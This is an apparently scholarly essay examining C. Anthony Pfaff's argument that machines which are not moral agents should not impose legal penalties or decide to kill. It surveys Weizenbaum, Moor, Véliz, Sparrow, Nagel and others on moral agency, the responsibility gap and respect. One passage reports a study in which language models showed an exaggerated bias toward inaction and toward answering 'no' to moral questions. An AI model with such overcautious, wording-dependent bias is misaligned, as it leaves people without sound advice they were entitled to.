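# Whether Machines That Are Not Moral Agents Should Impose Legal Penalties or Decide to Kill

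## The argument and the terms it uses

In March 2019, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who researches military ethics at the Army War College, considered whether machines may punish or kill people in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the online strategy journal The Strategy Bridge. He asked readers to imagine an artificially intelligent system that passes judgement on offenders. Such a system could conceivably weigh more data, and more kinds of data, than any human judge. He also considered a weapon that selects its own targets, so that a machine decides who dies. Pfaff saw the same fault in both, writing that a concern arises when "non-moral agents impose moral consequences on moral agents".

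The essay came after a year of protest. Google had announced, in large part because its own staff objected, that it would not partner with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, a programme to use AI in intelligence and targeting. The European Union had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a number of AI researchers had signed a pledge against machines that can decide to take a life. Pfaff asked whether such weapons are wrong in themselves, whatever good they might do.

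### Terms

A *moral agent* is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. For example, a driver who pulls over for an ambulance because somebody inside may be dying is acting on a moral reason, and other people would rightly blame her if she blocked the lane instead. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it is a moral agent. A parent who leaves a baby in a hot car wrongs the baby, so the baby is a moral patient, even though nobody holds babies responsible for what they do.

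Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, so Pfaff's phrase, which describes the people affected by a machine's decision as moral agents, suits a courtroom. It suits war less well, because bombs also kill babies, who are not moral agents, and a machine's decision to drop a bomb is no less troubling when the victims are babies. The argument about killing therefore has to cover moral patients in general.

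A *moral consequence* is treatment that someone has to justify morally to the person who receives it. Parents who ground a teenager for lying owe her an account of what she did wrong and why the punishment fits, but nobody owes her one if heavy snow keeps her indoors for just as long. The moral consequences at issue here are punishment and killing.

A *machine judgement* is an output that settles what happens to a person, with no human deciding the case. For example, a speed camera system makes a machine judgement when it posts a fine before any official has looked at the photograph. A *non-moral machine* is a machine that makes such judgements but is not a moral agent.

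An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon system that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening. A familiar example is a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, once the crew has switched it to automatic. Pfaff worries about weapons that target people rather than objects such as missiles.

A *decision support system* is software that recommends a target, sentence or penalty to a human, who then decides. Satellite navigation similarly proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff 2020), a longer treatment of the same questions, uses the term more broadly for any software that helps with planning. It describes how some units in Iraq used software to find the safest road for convoys, based on reports of attacks. The software once recommended a road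 that had earlier ranked among the most dangerous in the area. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was so dangerous, so the data showed no recent attacks there and the software rated it safe. Attackers hit the convoy that took it, and American soldiers died.

The difference between the last two terms matters to Pfaff because he thinks humans still show the people affected the respect they owe them so long as humans make the decision to kill or act on a decision support system's output. (In the 2019 text, "all employment of autonomous systems" breaks the human relationship, but the sentence is missing a "not", which the 2020 version adds.) He adds that even then the machine does some of the deciding and comes between the person who kills and the person who dies.

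### The argument in steps

Pfaff does not number his premises. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Machines are not moral agents (the agency premise).
2. Treating a person morally requires a decider who can stand in an interpersonal relationship with that person (the relation premise).
3. Penalties and killings are moral consequences, and so must come from a moral agent (the consequence premise).
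4. It is therefore wrong to subject a person to a legal penalty by machine judgement.
5. Killing is graver than any such penalty, so it is worse still to subject a person to a life-and-death decision by machine judgement.

In an "interpersonal relationship", one party recognises the other as a person and weighs reasons that concern that person in particular. Pfaff takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who takes it from Immanuel Kant's account of the respect that persons owe one another. The two parties need not be close, or even meet or speak, and the person affected may not know that anyone is making a decision.

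A court case shows best what the decider must be able to do. A human judge can imagine herself in the offender's place and wonder whether she would have acted as he did, which may give her a reason for leniency that she did not have before. Pfaff holds that a machine cannot ask itself this question. It also works from a list of relevant factors that somebody drew up in advance, whereas a human judge may discover during the hearing that something not on the list matters, which leaves her room for mercy. Because a machine's judgement has no such room, Pfaff calls it "impersonal and pre-determined".

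He applies the point to war in a note. He allows that autonomous weapons may one day discern several of the relevant factors, but says they would then be considering only reasons to harm, never reasons not to. This seems too hasty, since software that holds fire when its camera detects a red cross is responding to something that counts against firing. Pfaff would presumably answer that the software follows a rule about red crosses without understanding why anyone should spare a medic, but that answer relies on the agency premise and so can't be used to support it.

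Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3 alone, since no machine is a moral agent and penalties must come from one. The relation premise gives a reason to believe step 3. It holds that the source of a penalty matters even when the penalty is right, because punishing a person morally means treating him as a person, and this takes a decider capable of that relationship. This supports step 3 only if moral agents alone are capable of the relationship. Pfaff says something close to this, that only persons can show respect for other persons, but adds "so far at least". With that qualification, the objection applies to machines as they are now, and a machine that became a person would escape it.

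Step 5 is the least rigorous. Pfaff says only that if the penalty seems wrong, the killing seems "even more wrong". That follows if killing in war is the same kind of act as a legal penalty, only more severe, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. A penalty responds to something the offender did, whereas an army may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing worse than join the other side. Pfaff raises a different difficulty, that a state may owe its own citizens a justice that it does not owe to foreigners. He answers it by distinguishing promoting justice from avoiding injustice. A state need not secure justice for enemy civilians, but it must not treat them unjustly, so it should not use a weapon abroad that it would refuse to use at home.

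### Wrong even when correct

Pfaff's boldest claim in The Strategy Bridge is that subjecting people to such decisions "seems wrong even if the machine judgment were the correct one". Suppose a judge sentences one burglar to eighteen months, and a program gives the same sentence to another burglar with a matching record. Even if eighteen months is right for both, on Pfaff's view the burglar sentenced by the program still has a complaint.

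How hard this claim is to accept depends on what "correct" means. If it means correct by the letter of the law, the claim is fairly mild: the burglar lost the chance that a judge would show mercy and go below the letter, which the program could not do. If it means the sentence that the wisest and most merciful judge would have chosen, the burglar can complain only that no person made the decision. Pfaff needs this stronger reading if his objection is to hold as machines improve, but he supports it only with the analogy with the court and his account of respect, which will not persuade a reader who thinks only outcomes matter.

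In both its strong and mild forms, the claim distinguishes this argument from two others that people often confuse with it. The first is that machines make more mistakes than humans. The convoy in Iraq is a good example of such a mistake, and better data would have prevented it. This objection weakens as machines improve, and it no longer applies once they make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. Pfaff believes that military AI systems are often more precise than humans.

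The other worry is that nobody can be blamed when a machine does wrongful harm, which is called the responsibility gap. Pfaff discusses it separately from respect in 2020. If a justice ministry accepted full blame for every sentence its program handed down, someone would answer for the burglar's eighteen months, but the burglar would still have had no judge. In this part of his argument, Pfaff worries that the machines obscure "the good humans can do, even in war", such as when a soldier who has every right to shoot decides not to.

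### Pfaff's own verdict

Pfaff still rejects a ban, and writes that calls to eliminate such weapons or strictly reduce their use are "off base". Borrowing a principle from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum, he argues that a weapon that aims more precisely than people do, and never kills from rage or fatigue, puts nobody at greater risk than before. He concludes that a state using it acts for the sake of the people it might harm and thereby respects them.

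Pfaff's conclusion is surprising because it lets the respect come from the state that adopts the weapon, whereas under the relation premise it had to come from whoever decides the particular case. Anyone who accepts that premise as Pfaff first stated it has reason to be stricter about these weapons than he is.

### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and Moor

This idea is much older than the weapons debate. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was disturbed that its users believed the computer was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but wrote that "they ought not be given such tasks". He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, though "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Pfaff's boldest claim, made forty-three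 years later, is the same. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's passage at length. Berry thinks the distinction between judgement and calculation still holds for systems such as ChatGPT, whose output he regards as a computed decision rather than an exercise of judgement.

John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly, and the two traded replies in April 1976. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, set no bound on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that because a computer learns about the world through a different life from ours, its intelligence will always be alien in a certain range of human affairs. He gave the example of psychotherapy, fearing that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He doubted that anything with that effect deserved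 the word "cure".

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, attacked the underlying assumption that a computer cannot understand people because its experience of the world differs from theirs, though he did not discuss judges specifically. He pointed out that some people who cannot see, hear or speak develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The point is fair but not decisive, because those people still have human bodies and grow up among other humans, and a computer does not. Even if McCarthy were right about understanding, he would have shown only that a computer could do a judge's work, which Weizenbaum had largely conceded, and not whether it should.

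The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that testing can show how well a computer decides. He first defended the idea that computers decide things at all. A program that plays checkers surveys the possible moves, evaluates them and picks one, and he saw no reason not to call that a decision. A computer's record of right and wrong answers is enough to judge it by when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. When they are fuzzy, as in sentencing, people can examine the justifications it gives. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

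Moor answered Weizenbaum on the question of judges by arguing that an outsider may lack information but can be perfectly competent once informed. A computer that never catches an infection, for example, may be very good at making decisions about infections. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer would one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

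He then tried out three general limits on computers and found a counterexample to each:

- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, patients would have strong moral grounds for letting it decide.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. But some work is so dull or dangerous that a slightly worse machine is the better choice.
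- Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. But suppose computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took the wheel back.

Moor would bar computers only from decisions about basic goals and values, such as promoting human life and reducing suffering, because people need those to judge everything else a computer does. Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that nobody can keep values out of a computer's decisions, since deciding itself involves values. If Johnson is right, a sentencing program that weighs an offender's youth against the harm done is already making the kind of choice Moor wanted to reserve for people.

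Moor's paper also helps show where the disagreement with Pfaff lies. Moor restricted his question to computers that are not persons, and he held that such computers cause what follows from their decisions but are not morally or legally responsible for it. That view is very close to the agency premise, yet Moor would still have let a competent machine pass sentence, provided that people kept asking how good it was and why it should decide in place of a human.

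## What a moral agent is and whether machines are moral agents

Whether the agency premise is true depends on what a being must do, or be, to count as a moral agent. Moor later sorted machines into four levels, which Formosa and Ryan illustrate with everyday devices in *Making Moral Machines*. A kettle is at the lowest level, because its effects can matter morally, as when it burns someone's hand. A cash machine is at the second level. It behaves honestly because its designers made it pay out the right sum, but nothing in it represents honesty. A machine at the third level represents moral considerations and acts on them. An example is a self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane when it cannot avoid a crash and swerves towards the smaller group. Ordinary adults are at the fourth level, which adds consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about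 things.

Almost everyone agrees that an ordinary adult is a moral agent and a kettle is not, but philosophers disagree about machines like the car.

### Mindless morality

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give the least demanding definition of a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require an agent to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without outside prompting, and adapt its behavior. They count any such agent that can cause moral good or harm as a moral agent, even if it has no mind. An email filter that learns from what its user marks as junk would qualify, since it could send a hospital's message about a biopsy to the junk folder.

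On this account the agency premise is false, because many machines already qualify as moral agents. But Floridi and Sanders reach this result by separating accountability from responsibility. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains that they hold an agent accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also had the right kind of intention. The filter is therefore accountable for the missed biopsy but not responsible for it. Véliz objects that this makes no sense of moral agency, because calling something a moral agent already means treating it as something people can praise or blame.

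*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a different objection, that a program looks more independent to its user than to its designer. A filter seems to its user to make its own decisions, but its designer sees a table of instructions that fixes each response. The paper concludes that if the program cannot alter that table, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

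Floridi and Sanders may still be right that people need a word for machines that do harm on their own and need watching. But their definition of "moral agent" does not answer Pfaff. Pfaff's burglar wants a judge who can understand why a sentence is fair, and a program can meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions without understanding this.

### Consciousness

Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, sets a much higher bar. She asks readers to imagine a "moral zombie", a creature that behaves just like a human moral agent but feels nothing. It gives to charity without pleasure and could kill without guilt. She thinks algorithms are partial versions of this creature, since they already help to decide whom to hire, sack and jail. Her argument that neither is a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

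1. A moral agent must be able to act on moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. A fact gives someone a moral reason only if it matters to them.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it moves because of her pain, since it has never felt pain itself. A machine has the same problem and can respond only to outward signs of suffering, such as tears. These signs will sometimes mislead it, since a nurse is right to vaccinate a toddler even though it makes him cry.

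For Véliz, a machine would need some experience of pleasure and pain to be a moral agent, but it would not need to have felt every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been hurt in other ways. Véliz suspects that the machine would also need a body like ours, with a heart that beats faster when it is excited. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, agrees that an agent must be conscious to understand why killing or torture is wrong. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, applies the idea to war. He imagines a weapon that takes more care to spare lives than any tired soldier would, and observes that it still could not feel the weight of a decision to kill.

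The third step is the hardest to establish. Véliz argues that intelligence does not make someone a moral agent, since psychopaths can be highly intelligent and yet feel no remorse. That seems right, but psychopaths do feel pain and still lack concern for other people, so their case does not show that a being without feelings could never have such concern.

Véliz also argues that algorithms cannot question the goals people give them. She writes that a killer robot cannot think about the harm it does and become a pacifist. This claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, because chatbots now routinely refuse requests and give moral grounds for refusing. Their developers trained them to do this, but parents also train children to refuse to do wrong. Véliz's case that machines are not moral agents now has to rest mainly on the claim that they do not feel.

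### Whether morality can be written as rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) give two arguments against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so no machine can make moral judgements. The other is that a machine would not act for moral reasons even if its rules were perfect.

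In *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), John Danaher sets out the argument that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because people would first have to reduce it to a complete list of principles, which they cannot do. Purves and his co-authors support the claim that no such list exists by drawing on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes people as wrong. For example, a father who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break his promise if his daughter is rushed to hospital, so the rule that people should keep their promises needs an exception for emergencies. Somebody then has to define an emergency and say how large a promise it can override, and the list keeps growing.

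Danaher questioned whether a machine needs the list, since programmers could instead give it many cases and let it derive its own principles from them. Language models have since made this reply much stronger. Developers train them on vast amounts of text and then on feedback about their answers. Some developers also write principles for them, but nobody writes a rule for every case.

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Americans rated the advice of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the columnist's.

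*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, also from 2025, reported less favourable results. It found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a worker asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet about it. Both papers tested models that are now well behind the best.

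Even so, language models undermine the argument about rules, which was meant to show that machines could never handle a case nobody had foreseen. The models handle such cases all the time, if not always well. If a defender replied that a model's billions of numerical settings are themselves a kind of code, the same would presumably be true of the connections in a human brain, and the argument would then imply that people cannot make moral judgements either.

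Sparrow's objection in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) still applies after this change in technology. He thinks that trying to build ethics into machines misunderstands what ethics is, because the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A widow who tells a friend that it is time to stop grieving has an authority that a leaflet with the same words would lack. His view is plausible for personal advice but less so for law, where people expect a ruling to be right whatever the judge has been through.

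### Acting for the right reasons

In the second argument, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine might always do the right thing. They describe a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a state where most people belong to that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills as many enemy soldiers as he can, while obeying every law of war. Most people would still find something badly wrong with what he does, because he kills out of hatred and the just war only gives him an opportunity to do so.

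A machine does not hate anyone, so it is more like a soldier who is a sociopath. Other people's suffering gives him no reason to hold back, though he may follow orders perfectly. Purves and his co-authors think it would be wrong to fill an army with such men if others were available, and wrong to send machines for the same reason. They appeal to the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how people may fight, which has long required right intentions as well as right conduct.

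To pass this test, a machine would have to treat a fact as a reason and act because of it, for example by treating a soldier's surrender as a reason to spare him and holding its fire because of it. Some philosophers think this requires beliefs and desires, while others think it requires an attitude of seeing the surrender as counting in favour of mercy.

Language models weaken this argument much less. A model can write that a soldier who has surrendered is no longer a threat and should live, but this does not show that it gave that answer because of the surrender. People also give reasons that are not their real ones. A man may say he gives to charity to help the poor when he really does it for the tax relief, and his friends can find out by seeing whether he stops when the relief ends. Researchers can test models similarly, by changing the facts that should matter and keeping the rest the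 same, or by keeping those facts the same and changing the rest. The models that changed their advice with the wording of a question did badly on such a test. If a model passed every such test, that would be good evidence that moral considerations guide its answers. Purves and his co-authors could still deny that it has the right attitude, but they would have to explain what the attitude adds.

The practical objection is that good results may matter more than good reasons. Danaher imagines a human soldier who understands when it is right to shoot but picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine that understands nothing but picks one only 5% of the time. Most civilians nearby would surely prefer the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, which a machine without reasons cannot do. It also suggests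 that a weapon's behaviour may express the reasons of the commander who sent it, much as a letter expresses its writer's.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept much of this. They claim there is always a serious moral reason against letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, but they allow that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh it, so they do not call for an absolute ban.

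### Being answerable and punishable

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, from whom Pfaff took his idea of an interpersonal relationship, links moral agency to punishment. He argues that a being is morally responsible only if it makes sense to praise or blame it, and so to reward or punish it. People could dock any wages a machine had, lock it up, destroy it or stop maintaining it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that people find morally compelling.

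He offers a demanding test. If people punished a machine and later learned that it was innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine that passed would be a full moral person, and its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death. It would then no longer let armies fight without losing anyone, which was why they wanted it.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends a lower standard for moral agency. It proposes giving military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that records a wrong the robot has done and how serious it was, then changes the robot's future behavior. Criticism from others would trigger this state. The robot would not need to feel anything, and its moral abilities might be limited to its own line of work, just as a program that plays Go brilliantly may be useless at chess.

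The essay also cites a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where people had to find seven objects. Everyone found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many players argued with it, and 65% later held it at least partly accountable, whereas none held a vending machine accountable at all.

Players blamed Robovie, which shows that people are ready to blame robots but is poor evidence that robots deserve it. Experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, so the players were blaming a robot that was not acting on its own. Machine guilt also seems too limited to make a robot answerable. An email filter changes its behaviour when its user moves a message out of the junk folder, and nobody thinks the filter has accepted blame. Véliz would call punishing such a robot a show that distracts from the people who built it.

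### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's main concern is the responsibility gap. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial here:

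- **The programmer.** She may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people. And if it learns from experience, it may make choices that she could neither predict nor control. Blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander.** He accepted some risk when he sent the aircraft, as an officer does when he fires artillery that may land off target. But artillery does not choose its targets. The more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to punish him for its choice.
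- **The machine.** It cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. He therefore thinks it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can be responsible for what it does. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them.

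One reply is that armies already know how to assign responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can divide it among the people who make decisions at each level. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a human will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Sparrow objects that this punishes officers for things they could not control, but an officer does control whether to send the weapon. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though he cannot choose which child it bites.

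Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison of robots to child soldiers against him. They agree that perhaps nobody is fully responsible when two ten-year-olds unexpectedly commit a murder. But adults arm child soldiers and send them to kill. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and made them fight, is therefore responsible for the killings those children carried out. In the same way, they argue, people who send out a nearly autonomous robot are responsible if it kills unjustly.

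Simpson and Müller then consider simpler machines that sometimes fail, and compare them to bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge that withstands the loads and weather people can reasonably expect. If she uses too much sand in the concrete and it collapses, she is to blame. If she builds it properly and it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

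For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would limit how often it may attack civilians by mistake. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put civilians on the other side at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. Suppose the best available weapon met both conditions but still attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants. Those civilians would have suffered a terrible harm, but no one would deserve blame for it.

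One objection is that drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, whereas civilians do not choose to have enemy robots overhead. Simpson and Müller answer with the example of a dam. The villagers below it face the new danger that it will burst, but they are still better off if they were more likely to drown in natural floods before it was built. The comparison holds only if the war would have happened anyway. If cheap robots lead a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, civilians would have been safer without the robots, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge this is a serious concern.

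Their comparison with engineering also fits fairly well with the premise that machines are not moral agents. A weapon that is not a moral agent is more like a faulty bridge than a disobedient soldier, and it is hard to see how its "choices" could take responsibility away from the people who sent it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly argues that Sparrow and Purves both rely on an incoherent picture of these weapons. Anyone confident that machines are not moral agents should therefore worry less about a responsibility gap.

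### Why closing the gap is not enough

The burglar had no judge, even though a ministry answered for his sentence. Under the relation premise, a killing in war can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a defence minister accepts the blame for every death her autonomous weapons cause. She approved them months ago and knew nothing about the man one of them killed this morning. Taking responsibility for his death afterwards does not mean that she considered him before it.

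Skerker, Purves and Jenkins describe another wrong in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, one that remains even when everybody knows whom to blame. They suggest that soldiers give up only their right not to be attacked by other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. An officer who sends a machine to kill them therefore disrespects them, even if he is willing to take responsibility for it. Sparrow gave respect a larger role in *Robots and respect* (2016).

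Simpson and Müller reply that convention largely decides what counts as disrespect. They point out that few people now think it dishonourable to use artillery, and they expect robots to become equally familiar. Familiarity could change how it feels to be attacked by a robot, but it would not mean that someone had thought about the man before he died. Artillery is also a difficulty for Pfaff's argument, however, because a gunner who shells a distant ridge may know no more about the people on it than the minister does.

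### If a machine became a moral agent

Pfaff's wording allows that a machine could become a moral agent, in which case the first step of his objection to machine judgement would no longer hold. The machine might still be unable to treat people as it should, because it would also have to be capable of an interpersonal relationship with them, and an intelligent being with no interest in human lives might not be. To sentence people, it would also need legal authority, which most human moral agents lack.

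Whether a machine is a moral agent may become a practical question. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements, so developers who want such a machine have a reason to build one that does. People may then disagree for a long time about whether it is a moral agent, because making moral judgements is enough on some of the accounts above, while Véliz requires much more.

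Uncertainty about whether a machine is a moral agent should count against delegating these decisions to it as long as a competent human is available. Imagine a court that thinks there is a one in ten chance that its sentencing program is a moral agent. If the program is not one, then on Pfaff's view it wrongs every person it sentences. If it is one, it offers the court nothing in this respect that a human judge could not. The program might still be so much fairer or more accurate than a human judge that the court should use it, but the argument for using it would then rest on those advantages, and the slim chance that it is a moral agent would add very little.

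On Véliz's and Sparrow's accounts, a machine could be a moral agent only if it could feel or suffer, which would make it a moral patient too. Stronger evidence that a machine was fit to decide who should die in war would therefore also be a stronger reason to ask whether anyone had the right to send it to war.

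## Interacting with people and treating them morally

Pfaff's essay in The Strategy Bridge describes the interpersonal relationship in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He first writes that it "does not require communication" and that a person can be in this relationship without knowing that anybody might act on him. Two paragraphs later, he writes that the "ability to interact with other moral agents" is central to treating people morally. But a bomber pilot never communicates with the people on the ground, so it is unclear in what sense he interacts with them.

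Whether the relation premise rules out machines depends on what Pfaff means by "interacting." If it means holding a conversation, chatbots can already do it, and the premise gives no reason to keep them from judging people. If it means giving someone the kind of attention that only a person can give, the premise rules out machines, but it may also rule out gunners and overworked magistrates who don't give that attention.

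### Four meanings of "interacting"

To interact with someone can mean at least four things:

- exchanging words with them, as a hotel receptionist does when she tells a guest that breakfast ends at ten
- recognising them as a person, as a driver does when she realises that the shape in the road is a child and not a bin bag
- giving and answering reasons, as a teacher does when he explains why he marked an essay down, then raises the mark because the student had been in hospital
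- imagining oneself in their place, as a landlord does when he considers how he would pay the rent if he lost his job

People often talk to someone, imagine themselves in that person's place, or treat that person morally without doing the other two. A driver brakes for a child without saying a word, and a receptionist can recite the breakfast times without thinking about any guest. A con man may be excellent at imagining himself in a widow's place and use this to work out what to tell her. So imagination can't be enough for Pfaff, whose judge also has to let what she imagines count in the offender's favour.

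### From Nagel to Pfaff

Pfaff got the Kantian idea from Sparrow, who took it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel tried to explain why some acts in war, such as killing prisoners, are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. He was writing during the Vietnam War, when American forces were bombing villages to kill guerrillas they suspected of hiding there.

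Nagel argues that hostility towards a person must respond to something about that person. A passenger who quarrels with a taxi driver over the fare should not mock the driver's accent or let down his tyres, because these have nothing to do with the fare. Similarly, a soldier may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at him, but not at the man's wife and children, who do not threaten him, even if shooting them would distract the man and let the soldier take him alive. Nagel concludes that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject", so that he could recognise it as a response to him. An attack that fails this test becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

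Nagel tentatively connects this to whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say "It's either you or me." A torturer could hardly tell a prisoner that pulling out his fingernails is necessary to learn his friends' names. Nagel grants that a torturer who cares only about results might say that and expect a reasonable prisoner to understand. He replies that this would justify the torture only to the world at large. Treating a prisoner horribly puts the torturer in a special relation to him, so the torturer may owe him a justification that draws on that relation. Nagel admits that the suggestion needs much more work.

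Nagel asks the attacker to recognise the victim as a person and to have a reason he could give the victim, but he does not have to say it aloud. Nagel's principle is also more about whom an army may attack, and how, than about who or what should attack. A sentry gun that fired only at people throwing grenades would pick the right targets. It would fail Nagel's test only because a gun has no attitudes, and he also wants the act to express an attitude towards the victim.

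Nagel wonders in a footnote whether modern war is too "impersonal and large-scale" for anyone to fight it acceptably. If it is, his view would in practice require pacifism. He does not pursue the idea, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to use his principle against autonomous weapons alone.

Sparrow met the same difficulty in *Robots and respect*. He argued that the relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon decides for itself to attack, because in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. But he then objected to his own argument. A robot that is not a moral agent looks more like a tool, and the relationship would then hold between the people it kills and the officer who launches it. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. A soldier who lays a mine knows even less, since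 it is not yet determined who will step on it. If the soldier can still have the right relationship with his victim, the officer who launches the robot presumably can too.

Sparrow noted that the comparison might make people more uneasy about mines instead of less uneasy about robots. His own solution was to appeal to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on each society's conventions. Sparrow cited a survey in which many people were hostile to letting robots kill, and concluded that the officer does have a relationship with the people her robot kills, but a disrespectful one.

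Sparrow conceded that this made the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though still strong enough to justify a treaty banning them. The case is weaker because public attitudes change, and Simpson and Müller expect attitudes toward robots to do so. Sparrow could reply that the duty to respect an enemy is permanent and only the ways of showing respect vary, but if attitudes changed, sending a robot might no longer express contempt.

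Pfaff uses the same relationship but does not appeal to convention. He requires more than Nagel did, because whoever decides must also be able to imagine herself in the other person's place and find new reasons by doing so. Bernhard Koch, a German moral theologian, requires much less in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, published in Ethik und Militär. He thinks that whoever kills a human being should at least be aware of doing so, and that for a machine without consciousness, killing is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. Software can already label a figure in a video as human, so Koch must mean more by awareness than correct labelling. Like Véliz, he relies on the machine's lack of consciousness. He admits that his argument rests on an intuition and probably "stands on shaky ground".

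### Strawson and Darwall

Nagel never worked out in detail what it means to treat somebody as a subject. Two other philosophers say much more about it, though neither was writing about machines.

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson observed that it hurts just as much when someone treads on your hand by accident as when he does it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. People care a great deal about the attitudes behind the way others treat them. Strawson called the attitude people normally take to one another in a relationship the participant attitude, and it includes gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. He contrasted it with the objective attitude, which treats a person as someone to manage, cure or train. A father takes something like the objective attitude when he wonders whether his screaming two-year-old needs a nap.

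Strawson adds that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you may talk or even negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him". For example, a call centre employee who follows a script for calming angry customers may say all the right things, but nothing a customer says could persuade her of anything. So for Strawson, the kind of relationship Pfaff has in mind requires more than exchanging words.

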